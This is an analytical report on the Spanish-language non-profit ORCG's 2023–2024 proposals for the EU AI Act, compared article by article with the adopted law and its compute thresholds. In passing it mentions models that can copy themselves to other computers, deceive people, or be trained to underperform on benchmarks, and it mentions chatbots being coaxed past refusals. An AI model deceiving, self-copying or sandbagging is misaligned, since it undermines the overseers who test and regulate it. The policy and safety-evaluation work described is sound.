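# Proposals by the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales on the EU AI Act, and how the final texts compare

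## ORCG and how the EU AI Act was made

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, or Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) is a small non-profit that studies large-scale dangers such as pandemics, nuclear winter and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It writes policy proposals on them, mostly for Spain and Latin America. In 2023 it published recommendations on the EU AI Act (the Act), the European Union's general law on AI, while legislators were still negotiating the text. From 2024 it took part in drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers of models such as GPT-4 can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

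Several of ORCG's proposals appear in some form in the final texts. Comparing the texts shows how closely they match, but it is much harder to establish whether ORCG influenced the outcome, because other organisations were writing to the same negotiators in the same months, often with the same requests.

### The organisation

ORCG started in February 2023 as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, the name on its papers from that year. It calls itself a "scientific diplomacy organization", meaning that it connects officials with experts and publishes evidence-based proposals. It explains its focus on Spanish-speaking countries in its theory of change, arguing that most global risks can start anywhere, so prevention has to be a joint effort, and that several of these countries are well placed to help.

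ORCG always worked on other risks besides AI. In its first nine months, the team also drafted a chapter on extreme food catastrophes for Argentina's national disaster plan and wrote a report on detecting new infectious diseases in Guatemala. Under the name Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, it presented three focus areas to donors, and the one for AI covered only regulation in Spain.

*Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*, by JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues (2023), reviews that first year and lists seven authors. One of them, Guillem Bas, wrote or co-wrote most of what ORCG published on the Act. Bas studied international relations and then security and technology, and worked on "policy transfer" at ORCG in 2023, according to an event listing on Meetup. Another of the seven, Jaime Sevilla, also led Epoch at the time, a research group that estimates how much computing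 power is used to train AI models. ORCG takes its figures on this from Epoch.

Philanthropic donors funded ORCG, which early on cost roughly $10,000 a month to run. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* records a grant of $110,000 for AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* records another grant, made in October 2024, of $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a website on AI risk scenarios. ORCG reported at the end of 2024 that Longview Philanthropy had supported its work on the Code.

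It is not clear whether ORCG still works on EU policy in 2026. In December 2024 it wrote that it had funding for its AI work through 2025. In April 2025 it appealed for at least $55,000 within a month to save its other projects, and said that its AI governance funding was secure. The two-year grant for AI Risk Explorer would have run until about October 2026. In May 2026 Bas's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, still listed the title AI Policy Lead at ORCG, but people often leave such profiles out of date. ORCG's AI work therefore likely outlasted the 2025 funding crisis, but this is only weak evidence of any activity in Brussels this year.

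### A law about uses

The Commission, the EU's executive, designed the Act around what an AI system is for. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, explains that a system's risk class depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider (the company that puts it on the market) states in the instructions and sales material. The same software can therefore belong to different classes. If a provider sells a program that sorts texts by relevance as a tool for finding recipes, it has few duties. If it sells the program for ranking job applications, the program is high-risk, and the provider has to manage its risks, document it and monitor it after the sale. The Act also bans a few practices, such as social scoring.

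Regulating AI by its use works well enough for a product with one purpose. But GPT-4 can write a poem, mark an exam or help with a cyberattack, and its developer sells access to other companies, which decide what to do with it. Under a purely use-based law, most duties would fall on the firm that builds a hiring tool on top of GPT-4, although that firm did not train the model and knows little about why it behaves as it does. A list of sensitive uses would also miss some dangers, such as cyberattacks, because nobody markets a model for them. In *The EU AI Act*, Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024) therefore treat such models as a category that did not fit the original framework and required legislators to rework the text.

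The reworking produced several overlapping terms. In 2023 Parliament used *foundation model* for a model, such as GPT-4, that is trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The adopted Act instead uses *general-purpose AI model*, which also covers GPT-4. The term means a model that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products.

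ORCG mostly wrote about a smaller group, *frontier models*, which are highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a user develop a weapon. The nearest category in the Act is the general-purpose AI model *with systemic risk*, whose developer has extra duties. One sign of systemic risk is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis from a Brussels think tank, puts GPT-4 at about 2×10²⁵, above the threshold, and Meta's Llama 2 at 8×10²³, well below it.

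Two kinds of testing recur in ORCG's papers. In a *third-party evaluation*, people independent of the developer measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it can copy itself to another computer. In *red teaming*, testers look for flaws by acting as an attacker would, for example by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions it should refuse to give.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

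The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in plenary on 13 March 2024 (Gil, *Europe sets the course*). Most of the argument about general-purpose models took place in the last year and a half of that period.

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of both Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers sit. Each adopts its own position on the Commission's proposal. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission behind closed doors to settle on one text, in a stage called the *trilogue*.

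The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. It added general-purpose AI systems to the text and would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to them, with details to follow in later legislation. Parliament went further in the text that its committees agreed in May 2023 and the plenary adopted in June. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist member of the Parliament, later called the boom in generative AI a turning point for Parliament's proposal.

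Parliament added Article 28b, which gave providers of foundation models a set of duties regardless of how their customers used the models. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, govern their training data, reach appropriate levels of safety and performance, save energy, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Bas and colleagues compared these seven duties with the existing rules for high-risk systems and found a counterpart for every one except saving energy. So Parliament had largely extended the high-risk rules to foundation models, but in shorter and vaguer wording, and the vagueness became one of ORCG's main complaints.

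Other critics had the opposite worry, that the article would burden small developers too heavily. Splitting foundation models into tiers, with the strictest duties kept for the most capable, could address both concerns. Bas wrote in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* that this idea was "virtually non-existent at the beginning of the process". It gained support during 2023, and in October the Spanish government, which held the rotating presidency of the Council, proposed a separate category of "very capable foundation models". ORCG and others were arguing for tiers that same month, and Bas credited two earlier publications with the idea.

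Negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, after what Sousa e Silva describes as a 36-hour marathon session. The agreement kept two tiers, with some duties for all general-purpose AI models and more for those with systemic risk. The member states approved the text on 2 February 2024, and Parliament's lead committees followed on 13 February. Parliament held its plenary vote in March. The Act was formally adopted on 13 June, published on 12 July as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

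The Act's duties apply in stages, and the *AI Office*, part of the Commission, supervises those for general-purpose models. If OpenAI failed to document a model properly, the AI Office, not a national regulator, would take up the case. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus on AI" on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. Parliament voted for a compromise version on 16 June 2026.

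### How outsiders get a hearing

The Commission runs formal consultations on a website called "Have your say". Anyone may comment until the deadline, and the Commission publishes the comments. The consultation on its proposal for the Act took place in the summer of 2021 and closed before ORCG existed.

A trilogue offers no such opening. Organisations that want to influence one write position papers and try to get them to the negotiators and their advisers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, did this in July 2023 with *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023). ORCG followed in October with *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), which makes six recommendations. Its first page contains draft wording that a negotiator could paste into the law, and later pages give the reasons. Such papers draw on one another. For example, Bas took the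 suggestion that providers should check who their customers are from Brakel and Uuk. A sentence in the final law that resembles one of these papers may therefore have been influenced by several of them, or by none.

After a law is adopted, the Commission may invite outsiders to help write the detailed guidance. It did this for the Code through working groups in which companies, academics and civil society organisations commented on successive drafts. Small organisations can formally take part in this process, but they do not get a vote.

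Personal contact also matters, but it is harder to trace. ORCG had at least one link to a legislator during the trilogue. García del Blanco wrote a foreword, dated September 2023, to its report on Spain. In it, he praises the report as a step in the right direction but adopts none of its recommendations.

### ORCG's documents on the Act

The earliest of them concern a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which companies test their products against a set of rules with the authorities' help. A firm with a high-risk hiring tool could use one to work out what documentation the Act requires before that requirement applies. Spain ran the EU's first sandbox for the Act. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) held the closing event on 12 June 2026, with diplomas for the 11 systems that had completed the sandbox, and has published the resulting technical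 guides.

Bas posted proposals for this sandbox in April 2023, less than three months after ORCG began. In June ORCG followed with a survey of AI risks, based on a literature review and expert opinion, and then with a full report. *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023) presents the sandbox and the Council presidency as two ways for Spain to shape the Act. The sandbox would produce practical experience for other countries to learn from, and the presidency would give Spain extra weight in the final negotiations. The report's nine recommendations cover the development of AI systems, their deployment and the scope of the law.

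By the autumn ORCG was addressing the negotiators directly. Bas's research note on defining highly capable models is undated, but it cites the US executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, and ORCG listed it in its annual review on 14 December, so it appeared either in the last weeks of the trilogue or just after. Bas and colleagues published the journal article, which examines Parliament's draft, on 5 January 2024, four weeks after the political agreement and too late to affect the negotiation.

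In its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, written between the committee votes of February 2024 and the plenary vote in March, ORCG welcomes the rules on models with systemic risk and says it "contributed with information to the definition of a formula" that ties duties to criteria such as training compute. This is a modest claim of influence, and it is impossible to check because ORCG does not say who received the information or which passage it changed.

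| Date | Document or activity | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2023 | Bas, sandbox proposals | How Spain should run its trial of the Act | Published recommendation |
| 8 June 2023 | Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, risk survey | A classification of AI risks for policymakers | Published research |
| 15 June 2023 | Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, report on Spain | Nine recommendations for putting the Act into practice | Published recommendation |
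| October 2023 | Bas, position paper | Six recommendations for the trilogue, with draft wording | Published recommendation |
| 30 October to 14 December 2023 | Bas, research note | How to define the most capable models | Published recommendation |
| 5 January 2024 | Bas and colleagues, journal article | Whether Parliament's draft suits frontier models | Academic article |
| February or March 2024 | ORCG, retrospective | ORCG's view of the result and of its own part in it | Public statement |
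| From 2024 | ORCG, the Code's working groups | Comments on the drafting of the Code | Formal participation |

Only the last row involves an official procedure. ORCG's annual reviews for 2023 and 2024 list no response to an EU consultation. This is probably not an oversight, because the 2023 review labels three papers written with the Simon Institute as responses to United Nations policy briefs. ORCG's EU work also went beyond the Act. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, September 2024) urged the EU to use its public supercomputers for purposes including AI safety research and model evaluations. ORCG's contributions to the Code's working groups are not public, so any comparison with the Code has to start from the positions ORCG had already published.

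## Duties for developers: ORCG's 2023 recommendations and the adopted Act

In 2023 ORCG mainly wanted developers of frontier models to have independent experts test their models, to manage the models' risks from design onwards, and to keep control of the models after release. The adopted Act requires testing and risk management, but developers may do the testing themselves, and they have few specific duties to control a model once it is on the market.

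### The June 2023 report on Spain

ORCG first set out these ideas at length in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (2023), the English edition of its report on the Spanish sandbox. The report assigns seven of its nine recommendations to particular Spanish bodies, mostly to AESIA, the country's AI supervisory agency.

Four recommendations cover the development of AI systems. ORCG wanted authorities to search the EU's planned register for the systems with the most training compute, and developers to register these systems at least three months before selling them. Frontier models would then undergo independent audits, while stricter internal audits would be enough for other high-risk systems. The auditors would examine how the company is run, what the model can do and how customers apply it, mostly before release and then once a year. The developer would pay for the audits, which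 would take place on its own hardware or through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model without copying it.

For red teaming, ORCG proposed a national network of independent professionals who would look for ways to misuse a model and for weak points in infrastructure such as power plants. They would also study wider social harms by assuming a harm had already happened and working backwards to its causes. The fourth recommendation concerned risk management. The draft Act required providers of high-risk systems to deal with "known and foreseeable risks" until the remaining risk was acceptable. It did not specify how hard providers had to look for risks, so a careless one could plead ignorance, and it set no test for acceptable risk.

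Three more recommendations apply after a system goes on sale. ORCG wanted a shared database of incidents, because companies have an incentive to hide their failures, which other developers then repeat. The draft already required providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under ORCG's plan, the authorities would also compile these reports, remove the companies' names and publish a yearly analysis, much as the EU's cybersecurity agency does for cyber incidents. A second database would record risks that providers identified before they caused harm, since some accidents could be too severe to learn from afterwards.

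ORCG did not repeat the database proposal in its October position paper. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must keep the information confidential. The article does not create a database that other developers could learn from.

The other two proposals for this phase dealt with responsibility and withdrawal. ORCG wanted the original provider to stay liable when a customer changed a system's purpose and when copies leaked through poor security caused harm. It asked the Spanish government for a plan to inspect AI products and take dangerous ones off the market. It also recommended that providers reserve the right to cut off a customer's access.

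The last two recommendations concern the law's scope. ORCG recommended including foundation models, as Parliament was already proposing, and addressing military AI, which the draft excluded. It accepted the exclusion but asked for guidelines on applying international humanitarian law to military uses. It also wanted Spain and the EU to keep pressing for bans on lethal autonomous weapons and on automated control of nuclear weapons. To illustrate the danger, it cited a 1983 false alarm in which a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight for a missile and a human supervisor decided to wait for more evidence.

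The October paper no longer mentions military uses, probably because EU defence policy falls under separate treaty rules. The adopted Act kept the military exclusion, which AESIA (2025) describes as covering systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

AESIA's introductory guide to the Act is one of the main products of the sandbox. The participating companies, the authorities and expert advisers worked on it together. It is not binding, and it refers readers to more detailed guides on each requirement for high-risk systems, including risk management, which ORCG had wanted the sandbox to concentrate on. But it covers general-purpose models in only a few paragraphs and refers their developers to the Code. Toni Lorente of The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, had warned ORCG in an interview that the sandbox's lessons might not apply to general-purpose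 systems unless the sandbox tested them. Nothing in the guide indicates that the sandbox tried out independent audits of frontier models or a shared incident database.

### Parliament's draft and the policy literature

In their journal article, Bas and colleagues examined whether Parliament's Article 28b met the needs that researchers had identified for frontier models. They reviewed the literature and sorted its proposals into three groups: reporting to regulators, assessment of models, and control after release. They then matched each group with provisions in the draft and judged how well those provisions covered it.

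ORCG found a basis for reporting in the requirement that technical documentation state the computing power used to develop a model, but no explicit duty to notify regulators of a large training run. The figures might also never be entered in the EU database, where regulators could easily compare them.

Bas and colleagues called the draft's assessment duties "appropriate but insufficient and undefined". The draft named evaluation and testing as suitable methods but, unlike its rules for high-risk systems, did not make them part of a compulsory check before sale. Bas and colleagues feared that developers would treat the duties as mere recommendations. Parliament was cautious because, as it explained in the draft's preamble, methods for third-party audits of foundation models were still under development. Bas and colleagues accepted that the industry might know best how to test its models, but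 they thought competition would tempt some companies to cut corners. They suggested putting general duties into the law and leaving the details to later standards.

Article 28b was weakest on control after release, where it required developers to do little more than write clear instructions for the companies building on their models. National authorities could order a dangerous product off the market, but Bas and colleagues doubted that this would work quickly if the developer had no monitoring or safeguards in place.

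The method shows how closely a draft law matches the policy proposals that Bas and colleagues chose to include, but not whether those proposals would make models safer. To show that the proposals had wide support, they cite a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and others of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these experts, 98% favoured audits, evaluations, red teaming and risk assessments before release, 97% favoured evaluations after release, and 78% supported registering large training runs in advance.

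All but one of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed. That is strong evidence of consensus within the group, but the result depends heavily on whom the researchers chose to ask. Experts may also consider something good practice without wanting a law to require it of every developer. The survey is also not fully independent support for ORCG's position, because ORCG drew several of its proposals from Schuett's other work.

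### The three duties in the position paper

Bas turned these criticisms into draft law in the October position paper. The first duty it proposes is to have outsiders test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, and for its tendency to use them harmfully. The evaluators would also have to consider what users might add later, for example by training the model further or connecting it to software that lets it act on its own, because a model could otherwise pass its tests and become more dangerous soon after release. Red teaming would complement the evaluations, and third parties would carry out both to avoid conflicts of interest. Bas also wanted the EU to encourage evaluations during training, though he acknowledged that these would be harder to enforce.

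Bas's draft wording reuses much of Parliament's Article 28b. Parliament had given "model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts" as one example of a suitable method. A developer could arguably have satisfied this by asking an outside expert to comment on its own results. Bas's version has evaluation "conducted by independent experts" and no longer presents it as an example. It also extends testing into deployment, whereas Parliament's text mentioned only the stages up to development.

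The second duty is to run a risk management system throughout the model's life. The developer would first identify risks through evaluations, red teaming and techniques from other industries, such as working backwards from an accident to its possible causes. It would then adjust the model, usually through further training, and set the conditions of release according to the risks that remained. If a dangerous capability appeared, the developer might have to pause until its protections were good enough.

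Bas also tightened Parliament's Article 28b, which asked developers to identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks. Bas's version required them to continue until the overall remaining risk is "reasonably judged to be acceptable", a test similar to the one for high-risk systems. ORCG had criticised that test in June for being undefined, and the October wording does not define it either. Bas left it to later standards to settle how thoroughly developers must search for risks.

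The third duty, safeguards after release, had almost no counterpart in Article 28b. It involves several steps:

- **Gradual access.** The developer opens the model to users in stages, so that problems appear while few people can exploit them.
- **Customer checks.** It finds out who its customers are and what they plan to do with the model.
- **Usage logs.** It keeps records of requests and answers to detect misuse. Some leading developers already stored these for 30 to 90 days.
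- **Plans for correction.** It prepares to restrict particular users, features or uses, or to shut the model down.

Bas also proposed *joint and several liability*, under which each responsible party can be held liable for all of the harm. For example, a firm might turn GPT-4 into a hiring tool that discriminates against some applicants. If OpenAI and the firm were both liable, a rejected applicant could claim full compensation from either, and the two companies would settle their shares between themselves. Under the draft Act, by contrast, the original provider of a system would lose that status once another company substantially modified it or sold it under its own name. Bas argued that shared liability would keep the original developer available to help when something went wrong.

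A developer could object that it would be paying for changes it did not make. Customer checks and logs would partly address this by letting the developer notice risky changes and act on them, but it still would not control everything its customers do. The paper's page of draft wording also contains no clause on liability, so a negotiator who supported the proposal would have had to write one.

### The dispute over self-regulation

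In November 2023, with the trilogue nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules of this kind. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish *model cards*, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI and not from the technology itself, so the Act should regulate only uses. France and Germany also had young companies building such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and did not want to burden them.

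The argument had some merit, since even Parliament admitted that methods for auditing these models were immature. But a code without penalties would have done little about the competitive pressure that worried Bas and colleagues. It would also have left most legal duties with companies that build on foundation models but know little about them.

Researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations made a case broadly similar to that of ORCG's October paper in an open letter supporting Spain, which as Council president was seeking a compromise with binding duties. According to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023), a summary dated 29 November, they wanted the Act to focus on developers' responsibilities and urged negotiators to resist lobbying by large technology companies. The summary does not list the signatories, so it is unclear whether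 ORCG was among them.

The final text is a compromise between the two sides. Article 55 imposes binding duties, but developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

### What the Act requires

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers whose models carry systemic risk must also notify the Commission, which partly provides the explicit reporting that Bas and colleagues had found missing.

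Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing (red teaming). Parliament's draft had mentioned evaluation only as an example of a suitable method. Making it compulsory addresses one of the main criticisms in the journal article.

The adopted Act does not make outside evaluation compulsory. Article 55 does not mention independent experts, so in this respect it is weaker than both Parliament's draft and ORCG's proposal. Such experts appear only in the preamble, which helps to interpret the law but creates no duties. The relevant passage, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 114*, refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A developer whose own staff did all the testing could therefore comply with the letter of Article 55. The Commission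 might argue that state-of-the-art evaluation includes outside testers, but the Act leaves that question to the Code and to enforcement.

Article 92 of the Act still allows independent evaluation at the Commission's initiative. The AI Office may evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. This gives outsiders stronger access than a voluntary arrangement would. But the Commission does not have to use this power, and a model can go on sale without any such evaluation, whereas ORCG wanted outside testing for every frontier model.

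The table compares the main proposals with the adopted text.

| ORCG's proposal | The adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red teaming | Compulsory for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Adopted |
| Evaluation by independent experts | An option in the preamble (Recital 114); the Commission may appoint experts (Article 92) | Weakened |
| Risk management over the model's whole life | Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks from development, sale and use (Article 55) | Adopted |
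| Reduction of risk to an acceptable level | No such test in Article 55 | Absent |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Compulsory for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Adopted |
| Gradual access, customer checks and usage logs | No specific duty in Articles 53 or 55 | Absent |
| Plans for correction or shutdown | Developers report possible corrective measures (Article 55); the Commission may request withdrawal (Article 93) | Weakened |
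| Help for companies that build on the model | Documentation (Article 53), and further assistance for high-risk systems (Article 25) | Partly adopted |
| Joint and several liability | Not in Article 25, which transfers the provider's duties | Absent |

The general duty to mitigate systemic risks might still require the safeguards. If a model could help users carry out cyberattacks, for example, its developer might need to monitor how customers use it. Recital 114 also gives monitoring after release as an example of a measure developers can take. Unlike ORCG's wording, the Act lets developers choose other measures if those deal with the risk adequately.

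The Act relies mostly on information to govern the relationship between developers and their customers. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models, except for some open-source ones, to tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, sells it under its own name, or turns another system into a high-risk one. The original provider then loses that status, an arrangement Bas had criticised.

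The original provider must still help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted form of the Digital Omnibus, spelled out this duty in July 2026. The duty includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. A provider can avoid it by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 concerns complete AI systems, so the developer of an underlying model keeps its own duties under Articles 53 and 55 when a customer builds a product on it.

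If a model proves dangerous after release, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. In June 2023, ORCG had asked for developers to deploy systems in a way that allowed withdrawal, but neither Article 55 nor Article 93 expressly requires this. A developer that offers its model only through an API can stop the service at once, but a recall may come too late if users have already downloaded copies.

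## Which models to cover and who should supervise them: the proposals of late 2023

The duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk. To identify these models, ORCG proposed starting with training compute and suggested an initial threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The Act also starts with training compute, but sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. It does not exempt the most capable open-source models, as ORCG wanted. ORCG had also asked for an independent supervisory body, but the AI Office is part of the Commission.

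### The case for training compute

A regulator has to decide which models need strict rules before any of them has caused harm. In his research note on highly capable models, Bas argued that compute was a good first test because models trained with more of it tend to perform better. The link is weaker for individual tasks, and he acknowledged that larger models do worse on a few of them.

Compute is also fairly easy to measure. One method multiplies the number of operations in each pass of data through the model by the number of passes. Outsiders may struggle to check the result because developers often keep the necessary details of the model's design secret. The other method uses only the combined speed of the chips, the share of that speed achieved in practice (usually 30% to 40%) and the training time.

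Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 3.12×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and achieves 35% of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × 3.12×10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 9.4×10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than nine times ORCG's suggested threshold but just below the Act's. The run would cross 10²⁴ FLOP on its eleventh day and need 106 days to cross 10²⁵. At 40% utilisation, the same 100 days would give about 1.08×10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would fall under the Act's stricter rules.

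Bas therefore wanted auditors to check developers' figures against budgets and usage logs, and then against the size of the model and its training data. He suggested treating unexpectedly good results from little compute as a possible sign of false reporting, though a real gain in efficiency would also produce such results.

His last argument was that authorities can trace compute. Large clusters of chips need space and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies make the chips or rent them out at this scale. Bas suggested that cloud providers identify their customers and keep records of large training runs, which the AI Office could consult. He conceded that most of these providers are outside the EU, so enforcement might depend on other governments. The Act's rules on classifying models do not include this proposal and leave the reporting to developers.

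### ORCG's threshold and how it would change

The research note lists nine models above 10²⁴ FLOP, using Epoch's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.10×10²⁵ |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 7.34×10²⁴ |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 3.87×10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B | TII | 2.78×10²⁴ |
| Minerva | Google | 2.74×10²⁴ |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2.58×10²⁴ |
| PaLM | Google | 2.53×10²⁴ |
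| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Microsoft, NVIDIA | 1.17×10²⁴ |
| Ernie 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 1.04×10²⁴ |

Only GPT-4 also exceeds 10²⁵, so a threshold at that level would have missed its competitors PaLM 2 and Claude 2. Bas preferred a cautious threshold because a model can become more capable after release, for example through better prompts or new tools. But he did not want to go as low as 10²³, which would have added about twenty models. One of them was BLOOM, an open-source model from a large research collaboration, and he thought its developers probably could not afford the stricter duties.

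The figure was only a starting point, and Bas wanted no number in the law itself. His proposed definition combined "a wide range of high capabilities" with a resource-intensive training process. The Commission would set the thresholds in separate rules and update them regularly, after consulting bodies such as the AI Office and its own science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC).

Bas expected technical progress to push the threshold down. According to research he cited, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months. The computing speed that a dollar buys doubles every two to three years, which puts large training runs within reach of more developers. One reason to raise the threshold was that existing models need less attention as regulators learn to manage them, especially once newer models have overtaken them.

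At the rates Bas cited, better algorithms alone would reduce the compute needed for a given capability from 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 to between 7×10²² and 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP three years later. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability would therefore have to fall quickly, while one meant to single out the few most advanced models would have to rise as developers spend more on training. Bas described both pressures without saying which should take priority, and the Commission now faces the same choice.

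He also considered other criteria that could supplement compute later:

- **Benchmarks.** Standard tests, or counts of the tasks a model can do, arguably give the best picture of its abilities. But models soon reach the top scores, and a developer could train a model to underperform. Bas advised against using benchmarks yet, though he wanted the regulator to be free to adopt them.
- **User numbers.** These indicate how many people an incident could affect, but they are known only after release.
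- **Access to tools.** A model connected to the internet can do more, and more harm, than the same model without it. The developer may not know in advance which tools its customers will add.
- **Training data.** Some specialised systems are dangerous despite needing little compute, such as those that design drugs or find software vulnerabilities. Bas suggested that their developers disclose any large datasets on such subjects, although he doubted that the Act was the right law for these systems.

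### Classification under the Act

*Article 51* of the AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also include a model below this threshold if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

It uses a list of criteria in an annex to make that decision. The criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the dataset, and training compute. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the annex also covers the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. Almost everything Bas considered as a supplement to compute thus appears in the Act, mostly as grounds for individual decisions rather than as automatic tests.

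The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer in the worked example could predict the total before training began, if it knew its chips and schedule. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission expects such forecasts because training a large model "takes considerable planning", as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Under Article 52, a developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the category if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission must also publish and update a list of these models.

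The overall design is close to ORCG's, with compute as a first indicator of a broader idea of capability and the Commission in charge of updates. The reasons for updating also match, since the recital mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The main difference is that legislators wrote a number into the law, which developers can plan around more easily than a figure the Commission had yet to set.

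The Commission can still change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. This gives ORCG much of the flexibility it wanted, but the existing threshold stays in force until the Commission acts.

### Objections, and the threshold in 2026

Critics doubt that compute is still a good guide to capability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) points to efficiency gains and two training methods that may undermine the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, giving it abilities that would otherwise have required much more compute. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers and can improve its reasoning without another full training run.

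The Act partly addresses this. Recital 111 counts all compute meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. It does not mention the original training of the larger model used in distillation. If a small model proved as capable as the leading ones, the Commission could still designate it individually, but the Commission would first have to notice the model and gather evidence about it.

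Measuring compute has also proved harder for outsiders than Bas hoped. Many developers no longer publish the details needed, so Epoch AI often estimates compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the Act's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9×10²⁴, which is below it. Public estimates are therefore a weak check on a developer close to the threshold, though a regulator with access to the developer's records can do much better.

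Another problem is the growing number of models that pass the threshold. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more and another 22 that it could not rule out. The total is almost certainly higher now. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

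Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would help only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projections range from about 10 to 80, but the number grows quickly in every scenario. A higher threshold would also exempt some models that are at least as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the rule. The European Commission says that updates should ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models", which suggests that it would raise the threshold.

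In the meantime, the Commission has used compute for other decisions. Its 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bas had rejected this level as too low for the strictest duties, but here it mostly triggers the lighter ones. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model can also become its provider, normally if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

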